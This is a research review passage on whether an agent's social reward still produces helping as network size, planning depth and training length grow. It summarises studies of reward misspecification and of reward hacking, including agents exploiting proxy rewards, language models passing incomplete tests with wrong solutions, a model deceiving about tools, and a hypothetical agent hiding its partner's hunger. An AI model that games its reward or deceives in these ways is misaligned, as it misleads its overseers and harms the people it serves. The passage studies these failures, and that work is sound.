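Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used the method closest to a capability sweep in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of many sizes on one fixed reward function, the *proxy reward*, then scored them on a second, the *true reward*, which represents what the designer wanted and played no part in training. They varied the width and depth of the networks so that the number of parameters (adjustable connections) spanned two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. For comparison, six networks, each with four times the parameters of the one before, span about three orders of magnitude.

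There were four environments. In one, the agent drives some of the cars on a simulated road, while a model of human driving controls the rest. In another, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In a third, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for these environments:

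| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell with size? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
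| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five cases. In four of them, it dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the agent's behaviour also changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. In a capability sweep it would be a *trend break*, a change that the trend fitted to less capable agents did not predict.

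The clearest case is the one where average velocity replaces commute time. The agent's car has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge. To see why this pays, take some invented numbers. Nineteen cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone slows to 18 metres per second, the average velocity is 18. If it stays put and the others continue at 20, the average is

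$$\frac{19 \times 20 + 0}{20} = 19$$

The larger network scores higher on the reward as written, but the passenger on the ramp never gets home, so the average commute becomes much longer.

This reward is close to a social one because it depends mostly on how other drivers are doing. It fails partly because an average can rise when one person loses a lot and many gain a little. A reward for the average welfare of several partners would have the same weakness. Wei and colleagues' fairness exponent reduces this weakness, but only if the exponent is low enough. If we extend their formula to all twenty cars with equal weights, stopping still scores slightly higher at $\rho = 0.5$, by 18.05 to 18. At $\rho = 0.25$, stopping scores only 16.3.

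In two of the other cases, the larger agent less obviously behaved worse. When political cost was left out of the reward, larger networks imposed COVID restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of infection. That kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because restrictions without a visible reason may cause unrest. In the diabetes case, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment cost the patient more overall. Whether the true reward fell in these cases depends on what the designer included in it. The designer of a social sweep faces the same choice when defining the partner's welfare.

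Giving something too little weight did less harm than measuring the wrong thing. In four of the nine rewards, the designer counted the right things but gave one too little weight, and the true reward fell with network size in only one of these four. In the other five, the proxy measured something different from what the designer wanted, or measured it in too few places, and the true reward fell with size in four. Nine hand-picked examples cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that setting the social weight $w$ slightly too low may be less dangerous in larger networks than rewarding the partner's expression instead of its actual condition.

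Riverraid is the exception among those five. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score, which players normally raise by destroying enemies. Larger networks steered better, so they shot less and survived much longer. Because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints, better steering raised the true reward as well as the proxy. However, some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level while time keeps passing, which let them collect the survival reward without playing.

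The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things:

- **Training steps.** In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward first rose with training and then fell as the proxy reward continued to improve.
- **Precision of action.** In the traffic environment, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
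- **Quality of observation.** In the COVID environment, more testing gave the agent a better picture of the outbreak. The proxy reward again changed little, while the true reward fell slightly.

The training result appears to concern the same Riverraid reward that did no harm as networks grew. If so, an experimenter who varied only network size would have missed the failure and judged the reward safe. The other two checks show that the proxy reward can stay level while the outcome gets worse, so training scores alone would not reveal the problem.

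Pan and colleagues ran trained agents for 30 episodes each and found that these proxies correlated positively with the true reward in nearly every case, including several where the true reward fell as the network grew. Only the reward for average velocity had a negative correlation. So if a small agent's social reward closely followed its partner's welfare in a pilot study, that would be weak evidence that the two stay correlated in a larger agent.

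Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies automatically by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often a detector ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where chance would give 50%. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

### Networks with hundreds of layers

Most reinforcement learning agents have small networks, typically two to five layers deep. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers to reach goals in simulated mazes and manipulation tasks. Depth here means the number of layers, not how far ahead the agent plans. The agents trained without a detailed hand-written reward. Their value function learned from experience which actions tend to lead to which places, and the policy learned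 to choose actions that lead to the goal.

Performance often jumped at a critical depth that varied by task, such as 8 layers for a four-legged robot in a large maze and 64 for a humanoid robot in a U-shaped one. Behaviour also changed with depth. On open ground, a humanoid with 4 layers fell or threw itself at the goal, while one with 16 walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid with 64 layers still struggled and collapsed near the wall, while one with 256 learned to vault over it.

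These are changes in ability, because the humanoid pursued the same goal at every depth and vaulting was a better way to reach it. In a social sweep, a similar jump in ability could suddenly increase helping without changing how much weight the agent gives to its partner. Measuring the ratio of helping to ability at each network size would distinguish a change in ability from a change in that weight.

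Wang and colleagues also show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to performance. In three environments, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat every 4-layer network they tried, including one with 2,048 units per layer. That wide network had about 35 million parameters, while even a 32-layer network with 256 units per layer has only about 2 million. If an experimenter plotted both kinds of network by parameter count, performance could fall as the count increased. A sweep should therefore enlarge its networks in one consistent way, or treat width and depth as separate axes.

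Changing only an agent's network also changes what the agent experiences. Wang and colleagues separated the network's effect on experience from its effect on learning by having one agent explore while a deep and a shallow network both learned from its records. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer had a deep network, but both did badly when the explorer's network was shallow. In a social world, an agent with a larger network might likewise encounter more situations in which its partner needs help, or more ways to exploit the reward. If an experimenter trained large and small networks on the same recorded experience, any remaining difference would come from what each network could learn from it.

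The gains also depended on the learning algorithm. With several standard methods, deepening the network in the same way didn't help or made performance worse. Contrastive learning, the method that did benefit, improved little when trained on a fixed dataset. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes how hard it still is to add parameters in deep reinforcement learning without losing performance. A fall in helping as networks grow may therefore reflect only a fall in general skill, as with badly tuned settings.

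Where larger networks do help, the benefit may level off. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested teams of agents on several cooperative tasks. Performance rose with network size and then stopped improving, at much smaller sizes on the easier tasks than on a harder warehouse task. The 2,000-step limit in the food-sharing world could produce a similar plateau in a social sweep.

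The trend with network size also depends on what is measured. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to reach a target as soon as possible. As its networks grew from 4 layers to 32, its success rate rose from under 40% to 100%. But it spent negligible time at the target at every depth, because it lunged at full speed and fell over on arrival. A robot arm that had to push a cube into place went from about 40% to 90% success by hitting the cube so hard that it slid past the target.

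Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then changed the training objective so that the agent had to stay at the target for several steps in a row. With this change, both the humanoid's success rate and its time at the target rose with depth. Under the first objective, more capacity had made the agent better at reaching the target, which was what that objective trained it to do. Similarly, in a social sweep, the total food passed could rise without the partner being better fed over the whole episode.

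### Language models of different sizes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models of several sizes on programming problems, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests. At the end of training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters passed these tests with a wrong solution 8% of the time, compared with 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues call the pattern a threshold, but they tested no model between 1.5 and 7 billion, so a steep but smooth rise would fit the data as well.

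*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no threshold among models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A weak grader scored their answers to medical prompts during training, and a panel of reference graders checked the results. Larger models did better by the panel's standard, but the share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at each size. The two results may be compatible, because Beigi and colleagues' models already exploited their reward about half the time at the smallest size in the rubric study. The tasks are too different to combine the results into one curve.

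Language models also play social dilemmas, but they have no explicit social reward, and models of different sizes usually differ in training too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some comparisons within a company suggest that larger models cooperate more. Anthropic's two small models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four larger ones about 70%, while GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano. But the developer explained more of the variation than model size did, and over successive generations the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Greater ability doesn't always bring more cooperation either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025)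 and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) both found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than models that answer directly. Training choices can evidently outweigh any effect of size, so these comparisons cannot replace a sweep that keeps the reward fixed.

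## What happens when the agent plans further ahead?

One experiment comes close to direct evidence on planning depth. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) gave simulated agents a fixed weight on their partner's payoff and varied how far ahead they looked. Unlike the agents in Gathering and Wolfpack, these were designed to care about the other player. But they are not trained. Each one learns about its partner during play and calculates its moves from the payoffs, so the experiment isolates planning and does not test how planning affects what an agent learns during training.

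### An empathy weight in the prisoner's dilemma

Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, usually for 100 rounds, and choose their moves at the same time. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent values each round by the weighted sum of the two payoffs, with a weight of $1-\lambda$ on its own payoff and $\lambda$ on its partner's. The empathy weight $\lambda$ replaces $w$. Albarracin and colleagues work in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to minimise expected free energy. In this game, expected free energy is the weighted payoff with its sign reversed. In some runs the agent also gets a bonus for moves that reveal something about its partner.

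An agent with planning depth $H$ considers all $2^H$ sequences of its own moves, predicts the partner's reply at each step and adds up the values. It carries out only the first move of the sequence it picks, then plans again in the next round. Its choices are slightly random, so it usually picks the best sequence.

A one-step agent's choice is easy to work out. Suppose it expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$. It earns $3p$ by cooperating and $5p + (1-p)$ by defecting, so cooperation costs it $1+p$. The partner gets $3p + 5(1-p)$ if the agent cooperates and $1-p$ if it defects, so the partner gains $4-p$. The agent should cooperate when

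$$\lambda(4-p) \ge (1-\lambda)(1+p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda \ge \frac{1+p}{5}$$

The empathy threshold for cooperation is 0.2 when an agent is sure its partner will defect and 0.4 when it is sure its partner will cooperate. The threshold is higher in the second case because the agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator.

### The crossover and what moves it

When both one-step agents had the same $\lambda$, the share of rounds in which both cooperated passed one half near $\lambda = 0.40$. When Albarracin and colleagues fixed one agent's $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 0.7 and raised only the other's, the share passed one half when the other's $\lambda$ was between 0.20 and 0.25. They call the crossover path-dependent because cooperation does not begin at a single level of empathy.

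The threshold formula suggests why. In the runs with a fixed partner, the agent predicted its partner's choices as if the partner cared only about its own payoff, so $p$ was close to zero and the threshold was close to 0.2. In a second set of runs in the same paper, the partner was again at 0.7 and the agent again did not learn about it, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ both agents cooperated in 1.8% of rounds, compared with 49% in the first set. With the usual amount of randomness in the agents' choices, the formula gives 50% for an agent that expects defection and 1.8% for one that expects cooperation. The two sets of runs probably differed in what the agent expected of its partner, and that difference alone can move the crossover from 0.2 to 0.4.

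### Greater depth with a similar partner

Albarracin and colleagues tested planning depth by pairing an agent that planned one, two or three steps ahead with a one-step partner that had the same $\lambda$. The table shows the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated, averaged over 20 seeds.

| $\lambda$ | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
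| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.529 | 0.478 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Planning further ahead lowered cooperation by five to seven percentage points at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 0.4, and hardly changed it at other values of $\lambda$. Looking ahead matters only if the agent's current move affects what its partner does later, and these partners barely reacted. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the correlation between one agent's move and the other's next move was −0.076. Cooperating therefore brought no benefit in later rounds, and planning over more rounds only increased the incentive to defect.

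The drop is small, and because the partner always planned one step ahead, the runs don't show what two deep planners would do together. An experimenter could easily miss an effect of depth, because it would seem irrelevant in a test at $\lambda = 0.7$ alone. A sweep needs several social weights, including some near the crossover, and more seeds there because behaviour is less steady. With the partner's weight fixed at 0.5, cooperation within a run fluctuated almost four times as much near the crossover as above it.

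### Greater depth with tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Albarracin and colleagues compared planning depths in games against it at $\lambda = 0.3$ only, for 60 rounds with 10 seeds. The agent's own cooperation rate was 0.470 at depth 1 and 0.947 at depth 2.

The threshold formula explains the first figure. When the one-step agent expects tit-for-tat to defect, its threshold is 0.2, so at $\lambda = 0.3$ it cooperates. Tit-for-tat then cooperates in the next round. The agent expects this, so its threshold rises to 0.4 and it defects. The agent keeps alternating, so it cooperates about half the time.

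A two-step planner that knows its partner's rule compares four plans. The table gives the total value of each, for $\lambda = 0.3$ and for a purely selfish agent.

| Plan | $\lambda=0.3$, partner about to cooperate | $\lambda=0.3$, partner about to defect | $\lambda=0$, partner about to cooperate | $\lambda=0$, partner about to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
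| Cooperate, defect | **6.5** | **5** | **8** | **5** |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, defect | 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In every column, the best plan is to cooperate now and defect next time. But the agent plans again after each move, so it keeps putting off the defection and always cooperates. This happens at both $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.3$.

An increase in cooperation when an agent plans further ahead is therefore not evidence of a social drive. At depth 1, an agent with social weight $\lambda = 0.3$ cooperates half the time and a selfish agent ($\lambda = 0$) never does, so the social weight adds 50 percentage points. At depth 2, the first agent's cooperation doubles to 100%, but the selfish agent also always cooperates, so the social weight adds nothing. Researchers can detect this only by running a $\lambda = 0$ control at each depth.

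Albarracin and colleagues report no results for selfish agents that plan more than one step ahead. Selfish agents with a good model of their partner failed to cooperate with each other, but those agents also planned only one step ahead. They acknowledge that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation they attribute to empathy. The calculation assumes that the selfish planner already knows tit-for-tat's rule. A planner that had to learn the rule might defect from the start and never see cooperation returned. In that case, some empathy could still help by getting cooperation started.

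The clearest way to test a deep planner for a social drive is to pair it with a partner that cannot repay it. Albarracin and colleagues paired a one-step agent at $\lambda = 0.6$ with a partner that always defects. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated in at least 97% of rounds, earning nothing while its partner earned 5. A selfish agent would defect against this partner at any planning depth. The experimenter must also rule out indirect repayment. If the agent earns a point for every step the episode lasts, and the episode ends when its partner starves, a selfish agent that plans far enough ahead will feed its partner.

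### When depth only adds noise

The way an agent combines future payoffs can make planning depth appear to have an effect that it doesn't. Albarracin and colleagues' agents choose a plan with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the plan's total value and $\beta$ sets how strongly they favor the best one. If the programmer uses the average value per step instead of the total, the differences between plans shrink as depth grows, and choices become more random. Albarracin and colleagues point out this problem and use totals in their main experiment.

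The problem does seem to affect a supplementary experiment of theirs, in which the agent's prediction of its partner was fixed. The agent's moves couldn't change that prediction, so planning further ahead couldn't change which first move was best. Yet at $\lambda = 0.3$ mutual cooperation fell from 0.78 at depth 1 to 0.66, 0.60 and 0.56 at depths 2, 3 and 4. If the agent averages over its plan, expects defection and faces a one-step partner, randomness alone gives 0.78, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.55 at those depths, so the decline is probably noise. Experimenters can check for this by including a partner that ignores the agent's moves in the sweep, since depth should then make no difference.

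### Estimating depth and guilt in people

Researchers can also separate planning from social preference in people. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) analysed a ten-round trust game played by 195 pairs. In each round an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee decides how much to return.

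The model describes each player by three numbers. The first is planning depth, set at 0, 2 or 7 further steps. The second is how many layers of "what does my partner think of me?" the player reasons through. The third is guilt, $\alpha$, taken from the inequity-aversion formula without its envy term. A player loses $\alpha$ for every unit they earn above their partner.

Suppose the investor sends all 20 units, so the trustee holds 60. Keeping everything is worth $60 - 60\alpha$ to the trustee, and returning half is worth 30. In a single round, a trustee with $\alpha = 0.4$ keeps the money, because 36 is more than 30, while one with $\alpha = 1$ returns half.

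In simulated games, planning further ahead helped two guilty players cooperate sooner and earn significantly more. But a moderately guilty trustee ($\alpha = 0.4$) that looked seven steps ahead returned more than a fair share at first, won the investor's trust and then exploited it. One that looked only two steps ahead exploited the investor too early and built much less trust. The far-sighted trustee could exploit a short-sighted investor for almost the whole game, even when the investor had a more sophisticated model of other minds. In a sweep that recorded only the trustee's early generosity, this exploitation would look like kindness, so the sweep should also measure behaviour late in an episode. In other settings, an agent might stop helping altogether once it can plan far enough ahead to, for instance, put up a barrier against its partner's cries.

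Hula and colleagues then worked backwards from a player's moves to find the parameter values that best explained them. On simulated games, where they knew the true values, they recovered guilt very reliably but had more trouble with planning depth. When the trustee was short-sighted, they often mistook an investor that looked seven steps ahead for one that looked two, because looking further gave the investor no advantage with such a partner.

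The same problem affects the human results. Investors seemed to plan less far ahead with trustees who had borderline personality disorder, or who came from a group with lower socioeconomic status, than with anonymous healthy trustees. These investors may really have planned less, or their partners may have given them no chance to use their foresight. The estimates come from fitting a model to behaviour, and nobody controlled how far ahead the players planned. The results show that planning depth and social preference can be estimated separately, but not how planning depth affects a given person's kindness.

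### Foresight without a social reward

Among purely selfish players, the effect of foresight on everyone's welfare varies from game to game. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, analysed this mathematically for players who look $k$ moves ahead. In one of their games, two firms take turns choosing how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. At $k = 2$ they produce 12.5% more than at $k = 1$, and the combined benefit to firms and customers rises by 5.5%, although each firm's own profit falls by about 16%. As $k$ increases further, the gain in combined benefit shrinks slightly, to 4.9% in the limit. An experimenter who tested only $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ would expect the benefit to keep rising.

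Mirrokni and colleagues also found that in some auctions, short-sighted bidding can lead to arbitrarily poor outcomes, while looking two moves ahead guarantees good ones. But in a class of resource-sharing games, short-sighted players always achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible total, while players who look two moves ahead can end up arbitrarily far below that total. So without zero-weight controls, a trend with planning depth could be a property of the game.

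### Why deeper search can make an agent worse

The quality of a plan is limited by the accuracy of the model used to make it, so planning depth alone doesn't measure an agent's capability. If an agent predicts its partner's reaction correctly 95% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, it predicts every reaction correctly in 60% of ten-step plans and 8% of fifty-step plans.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of more planning in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model and plans with it. Before each move, MuZero runs a set number of simulations to build a tree of possible futures. It used 50 or fewer in most tasks. Giving trained agents 625 simulations lowered median reward across tasks by 4.7 percentage points. In a simplified Pac-Man with mazes the agents had never seen,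 performance rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply.

Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator delayed the decline to 3,125 simulations but didn't prevent it. Hamrick and colleagues blame errors in the value function and the policy. The value function is least reliable for actions that the agent rarely takes, because its training data includes few examples of them. When the researchers replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tries every action evenly, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. Similarly, a helpful agent that has almost never abandoned its partner may badly misjudge what would follow if it did, and a wider or deeper search would make it more likely to act on that error. Helping would then fall as the search deepened, even though the agent's reward still gave its partner the same weight.

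Search can also mislead an agent that judges every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial two-player games in which each position is a certain win or loss with best play. They varied the *critical rate*, the chance that an inferior move turns a winning position into a losing one. When the critical rate was 100%, a standard search algorithm chose worse moves as they increased its search from 10 steps to 100,000, whatever the other settings. The algorithm averages over the positions it examines. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good first move as after a bad one, so the averages are hard to tell apart.

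At a critical rate of 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. The effect is also uncommon in real games, although Nguyen and Ramanujan found critical rates above 0.9 in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled. They recommend plotting performance against search effort before relying on an algorithm in a new setting. For a social sweep, that means measuring both each agent's ability and how much it helps at every depth.

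### Depth, patience and the value function

Planning depth is how far ahead an agent simulates, while the discount factor sets how much it values later rewards. Hula and colleagues separated the two by varying depth while fixing the discount factor at 1 for every player. The tit-for-tat example shows why they need to be separated. When its partner is about to cooperate, a selfish two-step planner cooperates only if $3 + 5\gamma > 5 + \gamma$, which requires a discount factor above 0.5. With a social weight of $\lambda = 0.3$, the condition becomes $3 + 3.5\gamma > 3.5 + 1.5\gamma$, which requires only a discount factor above 0.25. This social weight therefore changes the planner's choice only when the discount factor is between 0.25 and 0.5, because above 0.5 the planner cooperates even without it.

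Albarracin and colleagues' agents ignore everything beyond the last step of their plan, so for them a short plan also means short-sighted preferences. An agent with a value function is different, because that function estimates all the reward that lies beyond the plan. Take a selfish agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that has learned the long-run value of playing tit-for-tat: 30 when its partner is about to cooperate and 27 when its partner is about to defect. If the partner is about to cooperate, then looking just one step ahead the agent compares

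$$3 + 0.9 \times 30 = 30 \quad\text{for cooperating with}\quad 5 + 0.9 \times 27 = 29.3 \quad\text{for defecting}$$

and cooperates. The jump in cooperation between depths 1 and 2 may therefore not appear in MuZero, or in the brain-like AGI that Byrnes describes, since both have a value function. There the foresight could come from learning instead, and show up as an effect of longer training.

### Search in training and search at test time

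An experimenter can let an agent plan further ahead during training or only afterward. In MuZero, planning during training also affects what the agent learns. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), search gives the network better targets to learn from, and the improved network then makes later searches better.

Hamrick and colleagues measured the effects of search during training and at test time separately. They scored agents on a scale where 0% is a network with random weights and 100% is the full MuZero. An agent that looked one step ahead in training and didn't search at test time scored 46.7%. Full search during training raised this to 90.3%, and adding search at test time added the remaining 9.7 points. Searching two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Go.

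Experimenters can vary planning depth at test time without training new agents. The MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), tested a single Go network, trained with 800 simulations per move, using other numbers of simulations. In a social sweep, this would show how the same learned values affect behavior when the agent plans further ahead. Training separate agents at each depth would show whether planning changes the values the agent learns. An experimenter could do both by training agents at four depths and testing each at all four, which gives sixteen combinations of training and test depth with no extra training. Albarracin and colleagues' experiment corresponds to varying test-time depth only.

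More search can also make up for less training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a predecessor of MuZero that is given the rules instead of learning them. During training, every network searched 64 positions per move. Jones then tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, so it would need to examine only about 4 positions per move to match a less trained network that examined 64.

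Searching 64 positions could mean considering 64 different first moves or one line of play 64 moves long, so the number of positions doesn't measure depth. But the result means a shallow planner with long training and a deep planner with short training can be equally capable. An experimenter could look for such pairs in a social sweep, using the agents that care only about the partner's welfare to judge ability. If two equally able agents with the same social reward help at different rates, then whether their ability comes from planning or training affects how often they help. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

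## What happens when the agent trains for longer?

More training usually makes an agent more skilful. Byrnes argues that it also changes what a brain-like agent wants, by bringing the agent's desires closer to its reward function. If he is right, the same social reward can produce decent behaviour at one training length and exploitation at another. No published study appears to have tested this by training agents on one social reward for very different lengths of time, so most of the evidence comes from selfish agents, team games and language models.

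### How training shapes desires

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes brain-like AGI as running two learning algorithms at once. One learns how the world works and finds plans, and the other updates desires, which are stored in the value function. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda improves a person's picture of the world without changing their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

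The desire-updating algorithm is temporal difference learning, or something like it. It compares the reward that followed an action with the value the agent expected, then moves the expectation part of the way towards the result. For an action that pays off at once, the update is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the expected value, $r$ the reward and $\alpha$ the learning rate.

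Suppose the Possessor in the food-sharing world gets its social reward from the Partner's expression. To use invented figures, feeding the Partner gives a reward of 1, and covering the Partner's face, which hides any sign of hunger, gives 1.5. The learning rate is 0.1, and the estimated values of both actions start at zero. The Possessor feeds the Partner in most episodes, so the value of feeding soon settles near 1. It covers the face only by accident, once every 100 episodes. After ten accidents the value of covering is 0.98, so the Possessor still prefers to feed. After the eleventh it is 1.03, and the Possessor starts covering the face on purpose, leaving the Partner hungry. A test after 1,000 episodes would therefore find a reliable helper, even though this change is only about 100 episodes away.

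Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*, when the value function fits the reward function so closely that it fits the errors too. In *under-sculpting*, desires stop updating while they still only roughly match the reward.

Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents followed this pattern, with true reward rising and then falling during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models, describes the same pattern in a search agent that could earn points for searching a lot, citing sources and keeping to the required format. Its reward and accuracy rose together at first. Later, with the training score at about 0.50, its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

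Longer training is not harmful in itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked deception about tools in two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini during reinforcement learning. Deception rose in the version that learned to cheat on programming tests and fell in the baseline.

Those models had no social reward. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) used one to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to talk to simulated users, each played by another language model that updated an emotion score after every reply. The reward was the final emotion score. On a 100-point test of emotional support, the trained model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Versions trained without a written reasoning step tended to settle on generic reassurance, such as "I'm here for you", and the better of them still reached 68.3. But the same type of simulator supplied both the training reward and the test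 score, so we can't tell from the gain whether the model learned to comfort people or to produce replies the simulator scores highly. To detect over-sculpting, an experimenter would have to save copies of the model throughout training and have them scored by people or by another judge not used in training.

Kindness could also fade without any loophole. Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that a resemblance between two situations affects behaviour only temporarily if the reward treats them differently. An agent might at first avoid letting its partner go hungry because that resembles being hungry itself, then learn that only its own hunger lowers its reward. A zero-weight control could therefore help its partner early in training and stop later. Short runs would then underestimate how much the social reward contributes.

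### Why stopping early is no simple cure

If exploitation appears late, developers could try to stop updating the agent's desires before the exploitation starts. Byrnes thinks a powerful AGI might manage without many new desires, since it could still learn about the world and make plans. But he does not think switching off all desire updates at a set time would work.

Early stopping helps with ordinary overfitting because a model tends to learn the simple, true pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that the desire a programmer intends is any simpler than the bad alternatives. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what other people believe. He expects an agent to learn the second first, because people visibly react when they catch it misleading them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he extends the point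 to Approval Reward, arguing that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Training may therefore never pass through a decent stage at which to stop. The Possessor went through such a stage only because it rarely covered the Partner's face.

The right stopping time would also vary between agents. One seed might produce eleven accidents in 700 episodes and another in 1,500. More generally, what an agent happens to experience first affects which desires it has when updating stops. Byrnes considers this *path-dependence* a minor problem.

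He is more worried about *concept extrapolation*. If developers freeze an AGI's desire for "human flourishing", the concept itself is still a loose bundle of associations that will change as the AGI learns. New technology may then create a situation that fits some of those associations and violates others. A person in that position would keep consulting their innate social reactions until they reached a view. An AGI without such reactions might form a preference almost at random, or stop caring.

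Byrnes thinks pausing only some updates is more promising. He thinks the human brain does this with compassion. A learned predictor recognises signs of other people but updates only when the senses detect a person. The rest of the time it keeps working without learning, so people don't unlearn compassion for absent friends. In the 2026 notes, he corrects an impression he had drawn from this example. He says under-sculpting alone leads to things like phobias and risk aversion, and niceness also requires the reward to depend on the right thing, such as a belief that someone else is happy.

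An agent with foresight may limit its own updates. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. A Possessor that planned ahead and cared about the Partner might never cover its face, and so never learn how much reward that brings. It would then keep helping at the same rate however long it trained, while a Possessor that couldn't plan would gradually learn to exploit the Partner. A sweep should therefore include long training runs at more than one planning depth.

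### When the social reward stops

A social reward may disappear partway through an agent's life. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates a learner whose caregiver rewards it for 6,000 episodes and then leaves. The learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and the caregiver gives it 0.4 when it reaches a green square.

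An ordinary learner's performance then fell rapidly to zero. Reinforcement learning should produce this result, because walking was still penalized and no longer rewarded. Other learners had also trained an *internal social reward model*, a network that predicts the caregiver's reward for each action. Once the caregiver had gone, the prediction replaced the missing reward, and these learners kept reaching the square as often as learners whose caregiver stayed.

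Rong and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment with a task that involves helping. A boulder blocks another player's path, and the caregiver rewards the learner when that player reaches its goal. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the learner kept moving boulders in new grids if it had the internal model and stopped helping if it didn't. Helping took the learner only a few extra steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether an internalised reward would persist under a serious conflict of interest.

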